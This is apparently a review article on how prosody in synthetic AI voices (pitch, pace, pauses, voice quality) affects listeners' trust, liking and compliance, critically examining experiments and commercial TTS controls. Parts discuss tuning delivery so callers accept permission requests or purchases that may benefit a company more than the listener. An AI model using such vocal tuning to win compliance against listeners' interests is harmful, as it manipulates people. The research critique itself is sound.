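# Designing AI voices to be trusted or preferred: what prosody can do to listeners, and when it becomes manipulation

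## What prosody is and how designers control it in a synthetic voice

Prosody is the pitch, intonation, pace, pauses, loudness and stress with which a speaker delivers words. "I need you to stay calm" sounds reassuring when a doctor says it softly to a frightened patient, but like an order when a squad leader in a video game shouts it before a battle. *Eleven v4* (Staniszewski and Dabkowski, 2026) uses this example to introduce a product from the voice company ElevenLabs that can speak the line either way.

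Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio, and current systems let a designer choose the delivery separately from the words. A bank or shop that uses a synthetic voice on the phone can look for the delivery that makes callers trust the voice, enjoy it or agree to a request. Whether that works, and when it becomes manipulation, depends on exactly what the designer changes in the voice and what researchers measure in the listener.

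### The acoustic vocabulary

Air from the lungs makes the vocal folds vibrate, producing a buzz that the throat and mouth filter. The terms below describe the vibration, the filtering or the timing of speech.

| Term | What it is | What a listener hears |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental frequency (F0) | How many times per second the vocal folds vibrate, in hertz (Hz) | Pitch |
| Intonation | The movement of F0 over a word or sentence | A rise, as in many questions, or a fall, as in most statements; with little movement, a monotone |
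| Speech rate | Words or syllables per unit of time | A fast or slow talker |
| Pauses | The length and position of silences | Phrasing, hesitation, or weight on the word that follows |
| Intensity | The strength of the sound, in decibels (dB) | Loudness |
| Timbre | The quality that distinguishes two voices with the same pitch and loudness | A bright, dark or nasal voice, and much of what makes a speaker recognisable |
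| Jitter | Small differences in length between one vibration and the next | Roughness |
| Shimmer | Small differences in strength between one vibration and the next | Roughness or hoarseness |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | The energy in the regular, repeating part of the voice compared with the noise in it, in dB | A clear voice when high, a breathy or hoarse one when low |

Jitter, shimmer and the harmonics-to-noise ratio describe voice quality, which many phoneticians treat separately from prosody. The ratio is measured in decibels, a logarithmic scale. At 20 dB the regular part of the voice carries 100 times the energy of the noise, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Every human voice has some irregularity, and a synthetic voice with none tends to sound mechanical.

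Hertz is a poor unit for comparing intonation because the ear responds to the ratio between two pitches, not the difference. Researchers often convert to semitones, the distance between neighbouring keys on a piano. A move from frequency f1 to f2 covers 12·log2(f2/f1) semitones. A rise from 200 to 225 Hz is about 2 semitones, while the same 25 Hz rise from 100 Hz is almost 4.

Two voices with the same standard deviation of pitch in hertz can differ in how varied they sound, which is easy to miss when reading experiments. Leschanowsky, Sergeeva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Modality and Speech Rate Manipulation*, built a synthetic voice from recordings of a British woman whose pitch averaged 210 Hz with a standard deviation of 30 Hz. Dubiel, Oplustil Gallegos and colleagues (2020), in *Persuasive Synthetic Speech*, used a male voice that averaged 144 Hz with the same standard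 deviation. The range within one standard deviation of the average spans about 5 semitones for the woman and more than 7 for the man, so his delivery would sound a good deal livelier.

Speech rate usually includes pauses, so someone who pronounces words quickly but stops often can be measured as a slow speaker. The British woman spoke at about 199 words per minute. This is somewhat faster than the best rate for remembering speech, which research reviewed by Leschanowsky and colleagues puts at around 180.

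Stress on a single word combines several of these features. Kochanski and colleagues found in 2005 that English speakers mark a prominent syllable mostly by making it louder and longer, although textbooks have tended to give pitch the main role. A designer can therefore make a word stand out by lengthening it without changing its pitch.

### From text to sound

"Neural" TTS does its work with trained neural networks. The system that Leschanowsky and colleagues used is a fairly typical research design, and it goes from text to sound in four steps:

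1. Text analysis converts the words into phonemes, the smallest sounds that distinguish one word from another. "Bat" becomes /bæt/, which differs from "bad" only in its last phoneme.
2. A duration predictor estimates how long each phoneme should last, counted in short slices of time called frames.
3. A neural network produces a mel spectrogram, a chart of how strong each band of frequencies is in each frame. This system uses 80 bands, spaced to match human hearing.
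4. A vocoder, which is a second neural network, turns the chart into a sound wave.

The duration step is needed because text is much shorter than audio. The three phonemes in "bat" have to fill well over a thousand numbers in a sound file, and the spelling doesn't determine how many. The system therefore repeats the information about each phoneme for as many frames as the predictor assigns to it.

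In the worked example that Leschanowsky and colleagues give, the predictor assigns two frames to /b/, four to /æ/ and one to /t/. A new frame begins every 256 audio samples, and the audio runs at 22,050 samples per second, so each frame adds about 11.6 milliseconds. Seven frames make 1,792 samples, or about 81 milliseconds. (The numbers are only for illustration. At this speaker's normal pace of 4.8 syllables per second, an average syllable lasts more than 200.)

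To speed the word up by 20%, the designer divides the durations by 1.2, so 81 milliseconds become about 68. Making it 20% shorter would instead give 65 milliseconds. A system that repeats whole frames cannot produce 5.83 of them, so it rounds each phoneme to the nearest frame, which here gives six frames, or about 70 milliseconds. This rounding noticeably changes the calculated length of a word this short, but the rounding errors mostly cancel out over a long word.

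Duration scaling is relevant to persuasion because it works on one word at a time. A designer can stretch "accept" and leave the rest of the sentence unchanged, which is how Leschanowsky and colleagues prepared the spoken permission requests for their experiments. Lengthening a word's phonemes can be enough to make it sound emphasised, but it can also make it sound odd. When 20 listeners rated the naturalness of the altered recordings, slowing "accept" to 85% of its normal rate already made a significant difference to the ratings, while the same change to "decline" did not. Other research systems handle pitch and loudness in a similar way, by letting the designer adjust the network's predictions before the vocoder produces sound.

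### Ways to get a wanted style

**Rules applied to the signal.** The oldest method changes finished audio by a fixed rule, such as raising F0 by a set percentage. According to Dubiel and colleagues, this processing reduced speech quality, and methods based on training data gradually replaced it. It still has an advantage in experiments because it changes a single feature and leaves the speaker, the words and the rest of the delivery alone, so an experimenter can tell what caused any difference in the listeners. Duration scaling inside a neural system keeps most of that advantage with less harm to quality.

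Designers can give a neural voice a particular style by training it on speech in that style, because the voice closely resembles its training recordings in accent and manner as well as in identity. To build a persuasive voice, Dubiel and colleagues trained a system on about 12 hours of professional debaters arguing for or against propositions such as a ban on gambling. For comparison, they trained another on about 12 hours of volunteers reading audiobooks. The debating recordings came from only 8 men, because the collection held few women and the female voices came out substantially worse.

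The bigger difficulty is that a style learned from recordings comes with the speaker's other vocal traits. Dubiel and colleagues tried to limit this by pairing debaters with audiobook readers whose synthetic voices had similar pitch variation and sentence length. In one pair, both voices spoke at about 200 words per minute, with standard deviations in pitch of 30 and 26 Hz. But their average pitches were 144 and 116 Hz, nearly 4 semitones apart, and the two men had different timbres. If listeners trust one voice more, it's hard to tell whether the debating style is the reason. The study also assumes, as the researchers acknowledge, that people who are trying to persuade actually sound persuasive.

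**Style controls and written instructions.** Here the designer uses one trained voice and asks it for different deliveries. The simplest controls are numbers. OpenAI lets developers set the speed of its generated speech anywhere from 0.25 to 4 times normal. Deepgram's *TTS voice controls*, the documentation of another voice company, covers inserted pauses and a speed setting that moves in steps of 0.05, with suggested uses attached. Deepgram recommends 0.8 for complex instructions and elderly users, 1.2 for quick alerts, and 0.7 for, among other things, "legal compliance". (A speed of 0.8 makes a message 25% longer.)

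Designers can now often control prosody with written instructions as well as numbers. OpenAI's *Text to speech* describes instructions for accent, emotional range, intonation, speed, tone and whispering. Hume AI's *Acting instructions* offers a similar list, but only the first version of the company's Octave model accepts written directions. All versions let designers set the speed and insert silence. ElevenLabs' Eleven v4, from September 2026, accepts a description of how to deliver a line as well as tags inside the text, such as "[laughs]".

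Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash TTS in the same month. Keverenge (2026) reports in *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor* that the model lets users control accent, pacing and emotion, and can copy an authorised voice from a 30-second sample. Google's *Text-to-speech generation (TTS)* explains how developers attach such directions to a script. The programmer Simon Willison built a page for trying this out, and an example in his *Gemini 3.8 TTS Playground* (2026) gives one character the delivery style "excited and gossipy" and the other "calm and unimpressed".

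The major commercial systems offer this control, and it takes no knowledge of phonetics. A designer who sets a speed of 0.9 knows what will change in the audio, but one who types "warm and trustworthy" names the effect on the listener and leaves the acoustics to the model, which may alter pitch, pace, pauses and breathiness all at once. This is convenient for a product team, but it brings back the package problem of training data for researchers, who have to measure the output to find out which features changed.

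Most of these settings are for developers, but listeners can control speaking rate in some products. Apple's Siri has long had a speaking-rate slider, and since July 2026 ChatGPT's voice has slowed down when a user asks it to (Bonifacic, 2026, *ChatGPT's new voice mode will slow down if you tell it to*).

**Models that learn from conversation.** A TTS system reads out a finished text, but a speaker in conversation also has to judge when to start, when to interrupt and when to murmur "mhmm" while the other person is still talking, which linguists call a backchannel. Uberti and Malkani (2026), in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, explain that older voice assistants relied on a small "turn detector" to guess when the user had finished. The assistant cut the user off if the detector guessed too early and seemed sluggish if it guessed too late.

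A full-duplex model listens and speaks at the same time, so it doesn't need to wait for such a guess. ChatGPT's voice mode uses OpenAI's version, GPT-Live. *Introducing GPT‑Live* (OpenAI, 2026) lists "mhmm" among the phrases the model uses to show that it is paying attention. In a voice like this, prosody includes behaviour towards the other speaker as well as how the sentences sound.

Dessa, which the payments company Block presented in October 2026, takes this approach furthest. Block's *Dessa* describes a full-duplex model trained from scratch on recorded human conversation, without any text. Block argues that converting speech to text loses much of the meaning, and gives the example "I didn't say she stole my CUDA code" (CUDA is software for programming graphics chips). Stressing "I" implies that someone else said it, stressing "she" implies that someone else stole it, and stressing "code"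 implies that she stole something else. A transcript doesn't show which word was stressed. In Block's recordings, Dessa laughs in the middle of a sentence, gasps at a surprise and gets louder when a person asks it to speak up, which Block says nobody taught it to do.

Earlier systems had already learned prosody from recorded conversation. *The Sound of Conversation*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes one trained on more than 10,000 telephone calls of about 10 minutes each, with the two speakers on separate channels. Moshi, another predecessor, listened while it talked but relied partly on text. *Okay, But Please Don't Stop Talking* explains that it processed one unit of text alongside 16 units of audio at each step. Standard Intelligence's *hertz-dev* could also listen while it talked, and it used only audio. Block's claim to be first covers only a "realistic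 live conversation" with a model that learned from speech alone, and it depends heavily on what counts as "realistic".

The evidence for that realism is thin so far. In *The robotic voice was a safety feature. Now it's gone*, Croucher (2026) is alarmed at how easily such a voice could pass for a person, but also points out that Dessa is a research preview with hand-picked demonstrations. Such clips can show that the model is able to produce a well-timed laugh, but not how often it laughs at the wrong moment.

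Dessa is also hard for designers to use when they want a particular effect. Block says that nobody steers it in the recordings and that it picks its own words, timing, voice and personality. Of the systems described here, it perhaps has the richest prosody and gives designers the least control over it.

With other full-duplex models, designers can have both. *PersonaPlex* (2026) sets the speaker's role with a written prompt and the voice with a sample of speech. *F-Actor* (2026) follows explicit instructions about the voice, the topic, who starts the conversation, and how the model should backchannel and interrupt. It needed only 2,000 hours of data, which is within reach of a university laboratory. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* announced in September 2026 that outside developers could build on GPT-Live-1, with custom voices and more control over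 how it speaks. A company can now decide how readily its sales agent interrupts a customer and how often the agent makes encouraging noises.

### What counts as an effect on the listener

A claim that a voice "works" can refer to any of four outcomes. They are easy to confuse, and evidence for one is often weak evidence for another.

A *rating of trustworthiness* is a listener's answer when researchers ask how honest or reliable a speaker sounds, usually on a numbered scale. Listeners can give one after a few seconds of audio, with nothing at stake.

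A *preference* is a liking for one voice over another. ElevenLabs says that about 75% of listeners preferred Eleven v4 to competing models in blind comparisons. Even if the company's own figure is accurate, it doesn't show whether those listeners would believe the voice, because people can enjoy a voice they would not trust with money.

A *choice or purchase* is an action listeners take on the speaker's word, such as picking a flight, buying a product or investing. Listeners' actions can differ widely from their ratings. Dubiel and colleagues had people book four flights each through a spoken assistant that tried to talk them out of their first selection. Those who heard the debater's voice rated it significantly more truthful and more involved than those who heard the audiobook voice, but they followed its recommendations no more often. The ratings alone would have made the debater's voice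 look successful, though a null result from a single laboratory study does not rule out a small effect on behaviour.

*Compliance* means doing what the voice asks, such as granting an app access to personal data. Unlike an ordinary choice, it may benefit the company behind the voice without benefiting the listener. Researchers can easily mistake stated intentions for compliance. In their first study, Leschanowsky and colleagues asked people to rate, on a slider from 0 to 100, how likely they were to accept a permission request from an imaginary app. Participants reported what they would do without actually handing over information such as a credit card number.

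## Perceived trustworthiness: which vocal features make a speaker sound trustworthy

*Evaluating trustworthiness across ethnically diverse human and commercial synthesised voices* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025) defines trust as a willingness to rely on someone in the expectation that they won't act against one's interests. Perceived trustworthiness is the set of traits, such as honesty, warmth and competence, that influences the decision to trust.

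Most studies use ratings on a 7- or 9-point scale. In others, listeners hear two clips and pick the more trustworthy speaker, a method called forced choice. (Some experiments instead count the money that listeners entrust to a voice, which measures trusting behaviour.)

*How do voice acoustics affect the perceived trustworthiness of a speaker?* (Maltezou-Papastylianou, Scherer and Paulmann, 2025), a systematic review by the same team, covers 24 studies published between 2012 and 2024. It cites evidence that listeners build up an impression of trustworthiness over the first 25 to 800 milliseconds of speech, so a greeting is enough. Only six of the studies clearly defined trust or trustworthiness, so listeners may have been rating different qualities, such as honesty, kindness or skill.

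### Why people judge a machine's voice socially

The usual explanation is the "computers are social actors" account, which Clifford Nass and colleagues put forward in 1994. On this view, people respond to a machine that offers human cues, such as speech, with the social habits they use on each other, even though they know it is a machine. *Are People Polite to Computers?* (Nass, Moon and Carney, 1999) reports an experiment in which people worked with a computer and then evaluated it. They gave kinder answers when the same computer asked the questions than when a different one did, much as people soften criticism to someone's face.

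Later work has been less favorable to the account. Leichtmann and Nitsch (2020) tested a related effect with robots, and their data did not support the prediction. Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, calls the account the most important theoretical contribution to its field but rejects it for desktop computers, the machines on which Nass developed it. Gambino, Fox and Ratan (2020), in *Building a Stronger CASA*, keep the core idea and argue that people may now have some habits they learned from dealing with machines, rather than only habits they learned from dealing with people.

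Voice design depends only on listeners hearing a personality in synthetic speech. They often do, even without a face or body to look at, according to research cited in *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025).

But listeners respond differently to a voice they believe is a machine's. In *When Machines Speak with Feeling*, Fan and Liu (2025) played short emotional messages, a mix of human and synthetic recordings, to 53 Mandarin speakers. They told 26 that every clip was human and 27 that every clip came from an AI. Trust ratings were 1.16 points higher on a 7-point scale in the group told the clips were human. Both groups heard clips from the same pool, so the difference came from the label, not the prosody.

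### Reverse correlation: working back from listeners' choices

In *Cracking the social code of speech prosody using reverse correlation*, Ponsot, Burred and colleagues (2018) randomly varied the pitch contour of the French word "bonjour", spoken by one man and one woman. They used listeners' choices to infer the contour the listeners had in mind. Most experiments test a hunch, for example that a higher voice sounds kinder, but this method didn't require the researchers to guess the right contour in advance.

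1. Software flattened the pitch of the recording to a monotone.
2. The software then gave the word a random melody. It drew a pitch shift for each of six points in time from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 70 cents (a cent is a hundredth of a semitone) and joined the points with straight lines.
3. Each of 23 listeners heard two such versions and picked the more trustworthy one. They did this about 700 times with the male voice and, on a different day, about 700 times with the female voice.
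4. At each point in time, the researchers averaged the pitch of the chosen versions and subtracted the average pitch of the rejected ones.

The result at time t is k(t) = C(t) − R(t), where C and R are the average pitches of the chosen and rejected versions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that at the fifth point the chosen versions averaged 10 cents above the monotone and the rejected ones 10 cents below it. Then k is 20, and listeners preferred a high pitch there. If pitch at the first point made no difference, high and low values would be equally common in both groups, and k would be close to zero. Together, the six values of k show the pitch contour that listeners preferred.

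To check the method, five listeners judged which versions of "vraiment" ("really") sounded more like a question, and the calculation recovered the expected rise in pitch at the end.

The pitch contour for trustworthiness rose quickly on the second syllable. The contour for dominance, judged by a separate group of 21 people, fell gradually over both syllables. The contours were much the same for male and female listeners, whichever speaker they heard. A higher average pitch also made the speaker sound slightly more trustworthy.

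A designer would want to apply this contour to any sentence. Ponsot and colleagues tested it on new recordings of "bonjour" and on other two-syllable words, which 19 new listeners rated. On "bonjour", the contour raised trustworthiness ratings, but not by enough to rule out chance, while inverting it clearly lowered them. On the other words, neither version had a reliable effect, although the dominance contour did carry over to them. Large increases in average pitch lowered trustworthiness ratings, so pitch can apparently be raised too far.

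Knight, Lavan and colleagues (2018) responded with a letter titled *The social code of speech prosody must be specific and generalizable*. The contour for trustworthiness generalizes poorly. Ponsot and colleagues found a way to make the word "bonjour" sound trustworthy, and they had stronger evidence for what makes it sound less trustworthy.

### Feature by feature across 24 studies

The Essex review covers 14 studies of human speakers and 10 of voice agents, such as assistants, robots and on-screen characters. Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues recorded the direction of each result but did not calculate an average effect, so an experiment with 30 listeners counts as much as one with 466.

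| Feature | Human speakers: what listeners trusted more | Voice agents: what listeners trusted more |
|---|---|---|
| Average pitch | Higher in 2 studies, lower in 4, no reliable effect in 4, dependent on the message in 1 | Higher in 6, lower in 1, no reliable effect in 3 |
| Intonation | A particular contour or more movement in 3, no reliable effect in 1 | More movement in 1, less in 1 |
| Loudness | A wider range in 1, no reliable effect in 1 | Louder in 1, softer in 1, no reliable effect in 1 |
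| Speech rate | Faster in 2, no reliable effect in 1 | Faster in 3, slower in 1, no reliable effect in 1 |
| Harmonics-to-noise ratio | Noisier in 2, clearer in 1, no reliable effect in 1 | Not studied |
| Jitter and shimmer | More in 1, no reliable effect in 3 | Not studied |

The evidence for giving a voice agent a higher pitch is weak. Six of ten results were positive, but none of those six studies tested the effect of a higher-pitched voice alone. One measured the pitch of the listener's replies, not the agent's voice. Another varied how widely the pitch ranged. Two compared recordings of British women, who differed in much more than pitch. The last two raised pitch and speech rate together, and one also raised loudness while the other made the intonation livelier.

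So none of the six shows that raising the average pitch of a synthetic voice is enough to make people trust it more. Two studies in the review varied only the pitch of synthetic voices, with 47 and 234 listeners, and neither found a reliable effect. The review calls the evidence on pitch in customer service inconclusive, which seems right for voice agents in general.

The findings on speech rate were more consistent. Listeners favoured faster speech in five of the eight studies that measured rate, and the one result favouring slower speech was only a trend.

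### How fast is too fast?

The strongest case for fast speech comes from one of those five studies, *Angry, old, male – and trustworthy?* (2020). Schirmer, Chiu and colleagues asked 20 Singaporean speakers with acting experience to say two bland sentences (one was "The politician faced his audience") in 13 ways, including happy, angry, doubtful and trustworthy. Eighty listeners, half of them young and half over 60, rated all 520 recordings on a 7-point scale.

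When a recording was one standard deviation shorter, the odds of a higher rating roughly doubled (the coefficient was −0.73, and e^0.73 is about 2.1). The odds were 1.9 times as high when a recording sounded one standard deviation more positive, 1.8 times as high for young speakers as for old ones, and 1.4 times as high for women as for men. Schirmer and colleagues conclude that fast speech mattered more than the speaker's affect, age or sex.

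Speed's lead over affect is small. The two coefficients, 0.73 and 0.65, differ by about as much as the standard error of either one, and the figure for affect comes from the young listeners only. Young speakers and speakers who sounded positive also talked faster, so the effect of speed is hard to separate from the effects of age and affect. The researchers tested each acoustic feature in a separate model, so they can't say how much speed would help an old or gloomy voice sound trustworthy.

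Their other acoustic results also call for some caution. Listeners preferred noisier, rougher voices and a lower pitch, but the pitch effect held for only one of the two sentences. The paper replaces a retracted version in which the team had measured pitch and loudness over whole recordings, including consonants that have no pitch.

Yu and Levitan (2024), in *What makes a conversational agent sound trustworthy?*, seem to have found the opposite. They used two of Amazon's neural voices, Matthew and Joanna, to ask questions from emotional-support conversations, such as "How is your life at the moment?" They combined three settings of pitch, three of speech rate and five of intensity into 45 styles for each voice. Each voice asked 10 questions in each style, which made 900 clips of about two seconds. They collected 4,500 ratings on a 5-point scale from 210 American listeners.

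The five least trusted styles were all fast. The least trusted averaged 2.90, while the most trusted, which combined medium pitch, medium rate and slightly raised intensity, averaged 4.13. In a regression on ratings adjusted for each listener's rating habits, medium rate had a coefficient of +0.40, slow rate +0.30, high pitch +0.29 and low pitch −0.17. Medium intensity also raised ratings (+0.31), while the loudest and softest settings lowered them.

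The labels are misleading, though. Yu and Levitan's "fast" voices spoke at about 300 words per minute and their "slow" voices at about 200, which is the normal pace of the British woman whose voice Leschanowsky and colleagues used. The sample questions in the paper average roughly 1.3 syllables per word, so the three settings are about 4.2, 5.2 and 6.5 syllables per second.

In the Essex comparison of human and synthetic voices, where faster speech also went with higher ratings, speakers' averages ran from 2.6 to 5.2 syllables per second. The fastest of them was therefore only about as fast as Yu and Levitan's "medium". Put together, the two studies suggest that trust rises with pace up to about five syllables per second and falls somewhere before six and a half, at least in English. (Japanese listeners in the Essex review preferred 8.5 syllables per second to 5.5, but Japanese syllables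 are short.)

Yu and Levitan's pitch labels have the same problem. Joanna's "high" setting averaged 203 Hz, at the bottom of the usual range for women, and her "low" setting averaged 131 Hz, much closer to a typical man's pitch than to a typical woman's. The female voice may have seemed more trustworthy at the high setting because it sounded like an ordinary woman. Ratings of trustworthiness and naturalness also had a correlation of 0.5, so extreme settings were probably rated lower partly because the audio sounded odd.

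Listeners didn't agree much about how trustworthy a voice sounded. Yu and Levitan report an agreement score of 0.21, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Schirmer and colleagues report 0.967, but that measures the stability of the average rating from 80 listeners. The standard conversion gives about 0.27 for a single listener. Both experiments suggest that average ratings are fairly stable even though individual listeners disagree a lot.

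### Synthetic voices against human ones

For the Essex comparison, Maltezou-Papastylianou and colleagues recruited six people in Britain, a man and a woman from each of three groups (White, Black and South Asian). They matched these speakers with six commercial voices that had British, Nigerian and Indian accents. All 12 voices said three neutral sentences, such as "Hi, the shops are still open." The human speakers recorded everything twice, first in their natural tone and then trying to sound trustworthy. In the UK, 180 adults, 60 from each group, rated the voices on a 7-point scale.

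The synthetic voices were rated about 0.9 of a point more trustworthy than the people speaking naturally. This is a large effect, but the people had recorded themselves at home on their own microphones, while commercial voices come with clean audio and polished delivery. The result shows only that an off-the-shelf voice can sound more trustworthy than an untrained person reading a dull sentence.

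When the same people tried to sound trustworthy, their ratings rose by almost one point and the overall difference was no longer significant (F = 0.88, p = 0.35). Only the two White speakers scored higher than the synthetic voices. The abstract reports an advantage for human speakers in general, which the paper's analysis doesn't support.

Nobody told the six speakers how to sound trustworthy, but all of them raised their average pitch, by 1.5 to nearly 8 semitones, and five spoke faster. The ratings partly support these choices. Across all the recordings, higher pitch and shorter duration both predicted more trust. Less jitter and shimmer also predicted more trust, but so did a noisier voice, which is hard to reconcile with a preference for smoothness. The model may not have been able to separate the effects of ten overlapping features using 12 speakers, six of them in two versions.

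Ratings also varied with the speaker's accent and ethnicity. In the natural recordings, listeners from all three groups rated the White speakers above the Black speakers, by 0.77 of a point, and above the South Asian speakers, by 0.53. Ratings of the synthetic voices did not differ reliably by accent. With only one male and one female speaker per group, we can't tell how much of the gap reflects prejudice and how much reflects those particular people. Still, a designer who copies the prosody of the highest-rated speakers could be copying a bias.

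### Is there a recipe for a trustworthy voice?

The Essex team suggest that designers aim for "moderately fast speech, elevated pitch, and reduced vocal irregularities", but add that the right settings depend on the situation. The evidence supports this caveat more strongly than it supports the specific recommendations.

Moderate speed has the most consistent support, within the limits above. However, results from the two telehealth studies in their review favoured a slower, lower and softer voice, though not significantly, while people in a simulated fire emergency trusted a fast, high and urgent voice more.

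The effect of raised pitch on perceived trustworthiness depends heavily on how researchers ask the question. In 2014, McAleer and colleagues had listeners rate 64 Scottish recordings of "hello" on a scale, and men with higher-pitched voices scored better. Tsantani and colleagues later took 33 of those voices, shifted their pitch up or down by 20 Hz and asked listeners to choose between the two versions. Listeners chose the lower-pitched version more often. The first study compared different people and the second compared two versions of the same person, so they may not have measured the same preference.

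The effect of pitch also depends on what the speaker says. In a Canadian experiment from the review, women trusted lower-pitched men more when the men said something kind, but higher-pitched men more when they said something hostile, perhaps because a higher voice makes a hostile remark less threatening.

One popular theory, the "frequency code", links high pitch with small size and submission, and therefore with politeness. But *Rethinking the frequency code* analysed 101 speakers of seven languages and found that, on average, people lower their pitch when they are being polite. The paper calls pitch "pluripotential", meaning that it can signal many things depending on context. For example, French listeners heard a rising pitch as trustworthy in "bonjour", but in *Listeners' perceptions of the certainty and honesty of a speaker*, which used the same method with made-up words, a rising pitch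 made speakers sound less honest.

Studies disagree about whether smoother voices sound more trustworthy. Less jitter and shimmer went with more trust in the Essex comparison but less trust in Singapore. Fan and Liu found that recordings with more jitter and shimmer sounded much more natural (correlations of 0.73 and 0.76), so removing every irregularity could backfire. Which voices people trust may also depend on the listener's background. British listeners trusted Scottish speakers more when their voices were noisier, while Spanish listeners trusted them more when their voices were clearer, possibly because clear speech is easier to follow in a foreign language.

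Even a correct list of the vocal features that make a speaker sound trustworthy would not be enough to design a voice, because the features affect each other. In *What Makes Synthetic Speech Sound Sarcastic?* (2026), the effect of speech rate on how natural a synthetic voice sounded depended on its pitch contour and loudness. A designer who found the best rate for one contour would have to test rates again after changing the contour.

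The experiments are more useful as a guide to what to avoid. Speech at 300 words per minute, an unusually deep female voice and a greeting with its pitch pattern inverted all reduced trust in controlled tests, while the best-rated styles varied and had similar scores. A company can do without a universal recipe by trying many versions of its own script on its customers and keeping whichever they rate highest. The Essex review gives product teams similar advice, suggesting that they adjust pitch and speed a little at a time, then test again.

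## Preference: liking a voice, using it longer and hearing oneself in it

Liking a voice and trusting it don't always go together. Many drivers follow directions from a satnav whose voice irritates them, and people can enjoy listening to a radio comedian without trusting the comedian's investment tips. Companies don't always need both responses. A meditation app needs a voice that people want to hear every evening, while a bank's fraud line mainly needs customers to believe the warning.

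Researchers measure liking by asking how pleasant or attractive a voice is, asking whether the listener would want to talk to the speaker, or recording how long people keep using a product. These measures can give different results. *Attractive synthetic voices* (Bruder, Breda and Larrouy-Maestri, 2025) cites a study in which gay men rated women's voices as pleasant but not attractive.

However, ratings of liking and trust usually rise together. Bruder and colleagues cite research showing that impressions of attractiveness, trustworthiness and professionalism are highly correlated. Someone who likes a voice in the first two seconds may rate it highly on everything, so a link between liking and trust on a questionnaire may reflect a single good impression.

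### What makes a voice attractive

At the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics, Bruder and colleagues played 75 Americans the sentence "Kids are talking by the door" in eight voices, four from actors and four from commercial neural TTS. Each voice used four styles, roughly neutral, happy, sad and angry. The listeners rated on a 7-point scale how attractive the voice was and how much they would like to interact with "this person", then picked the emotion they heard. Nobody had yet told them that some of the voices were synthetic.

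On average, listeners rated the human voices higher than the synthetic ones for both attractiveness (4.28 versus 3.45) and willingness to interact (4.10 versus 3.49). They did so even though they correctly labelled only 55% of the synthetic voices when the researchers later asked them to sort the clips.

This is the opposite of the Essex result for people speaking naturally. The choice of speakers is a simpler explanation, since the Essex speakers were untrained and the Max Planck team used actors, but it might also be that human voices are more likeable and synthetic ones more credible. The Max Planck team's synthetic voices also date from December 2022, which is old for this technology.

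Clips that sounded happy scored higher on both scales than clips with no obvious emotion, and sad or angry clips scored lower. The analysis used the emotion each listener reported hearing, which matched the intended emotion in only 52% of responses to synthetic clips, compared with 67% for human ones. A designer therefore can't count on a "cheerful" setting to bring the same benefit. Some of the mismatch comes from the settings available. For example, one company had no "happy" setting, so the researchers used "admiration". People who already like a voice may also be more likely to hear it as happy.

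Pias, Freel and colleagues (2024), in *Building Trust Through Voice*, studied how tone, attractiveness and trust are related. They asked 335 people to imagine checking product reviews with a voice assistant, and each person heard one review lasting 12 to 17 seconds. Good reviews were read in a positive or neutral tone, and bad reviews in a negative or neutral one. They also measured intentions to buy.

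Listeners found the positive and neutral tones about equally attractive, and both more attractive than the negative tone. Those who found the voice more attractive also trusted the assistant more. Pias and colleagues conclude that tone affects attractiveness, which affects trust.

Only the first half of that chain was tested experimentally. The researchers assigned the tones at random, but they couldn't assign people to find a voice attractive, so the second half is a correlation. They also measured attractiveness and trust in the same questionnaire, so a single good impression could have produced that correlation. Nobody in the study heard bad news in a cheerful voice, a combination that a company might well want to use.

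The written comments help explain why the neutral tone did so well. Some participants called the positive voice authentic and friendly, but others preferred the neutral one because it seemed unbiased. One said that the neutral voice "was giving more factual statements, rather than opinions." Product reviews are opinions, so the neutral delivery seems to have made them sound more factual to this listener.

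### A comfortable pace

Speech rate affects whether people want to use an assistant as well as how trustworthy it sounds. Penn State Smeal's *Moderate voice speed and conversation-like interactions encourage users to see digital assistants* describes three experiments on this that Brett Christenson, Christine Ringler and Nancy Sirianni published in 2023.

In one study, 753 people drew up a personal budget with an assistant that read its script slowly, at a moderate pace or fast. Those who heard the moderate pace said they were more likely to use such an assistant. In another, 266 people made a health plan, either listening to a monologue or having a conversation with the assistant. With the monologue, the moderate pace made people about 5.5 times as likely to share their contact details as the fast pace, and about twice as likely as the slow pace. Conversation reduced the disadvantage of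 the fast and slow voices.

The meaning of a ratio of 5.5 depends on whether it compares proportions or odds. To use invented figures, 55% of people agreeing at the moderate pace and 10% at the fast pace would give a ratio of 5.5 for proportions, while 60% and 21% would give about the same ratio for odds, which many statistical models use. The result also covers only what people said they would do.

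In the third experiment, 252 people looked up a dessert recipe with an Amazon Echo. A moderate pace again made them more willing to order the ingredients through the device. But they saw Alexa as more like a partner than a servant when it spoke at a fast or moderate pace, compared with a slow one. Apparently, people can see a fast-talking assistant as a better companion than a slow one and still not want to use it.

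Christenson and his co-authors set the pace themselves, so their results show the effect of pace on stated intentions. Still, as with Yu and Levitan's labels, a designer can't use "moderate" without knowing the pace in words per minute. The more useful finding may be that pace matters less in conversation. An agent that takes turns with the caller can probably vary its pace more than one that reads out a long message.

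### Do people prefer voices that sound human?

The roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like a robot more as it becomes more human-like, until it is almost human and suddenly seems eerie. Designers of near-human machines often worry about this "uncanny valley". If voices worked this way, a slightly robotic voice could be a safer choice than a nearly human one.

In *The Human Takes It All*, Kühne, Fischer and Zhou (2020) expected this pattern but found the opposite. They played 95 adults five lines from interviews with a robot called Sophia, one of which mentioned a "quest to take over the world". Participants heard the same lines in a human voice, a synthetic voice from IBM's Watson and Sophia's own voice. The more human a voice sounded to listeners, the less eerie they found the speaker. They also liked a more human-sounding voice better, but this held for only one of the two synthetic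 voices.

These correlations are between ratings from the same people, so they don't show the effect of making one voice more human. Two synthetic voices are also too few to show an uncanny valley, which would take voices ranging from robotic to human. In a study that Kühne and colleagues cite, which used 13 German voices made by five methods, liking rose steadily with human-likeness. The synthetic voices in both studies are well out of date.

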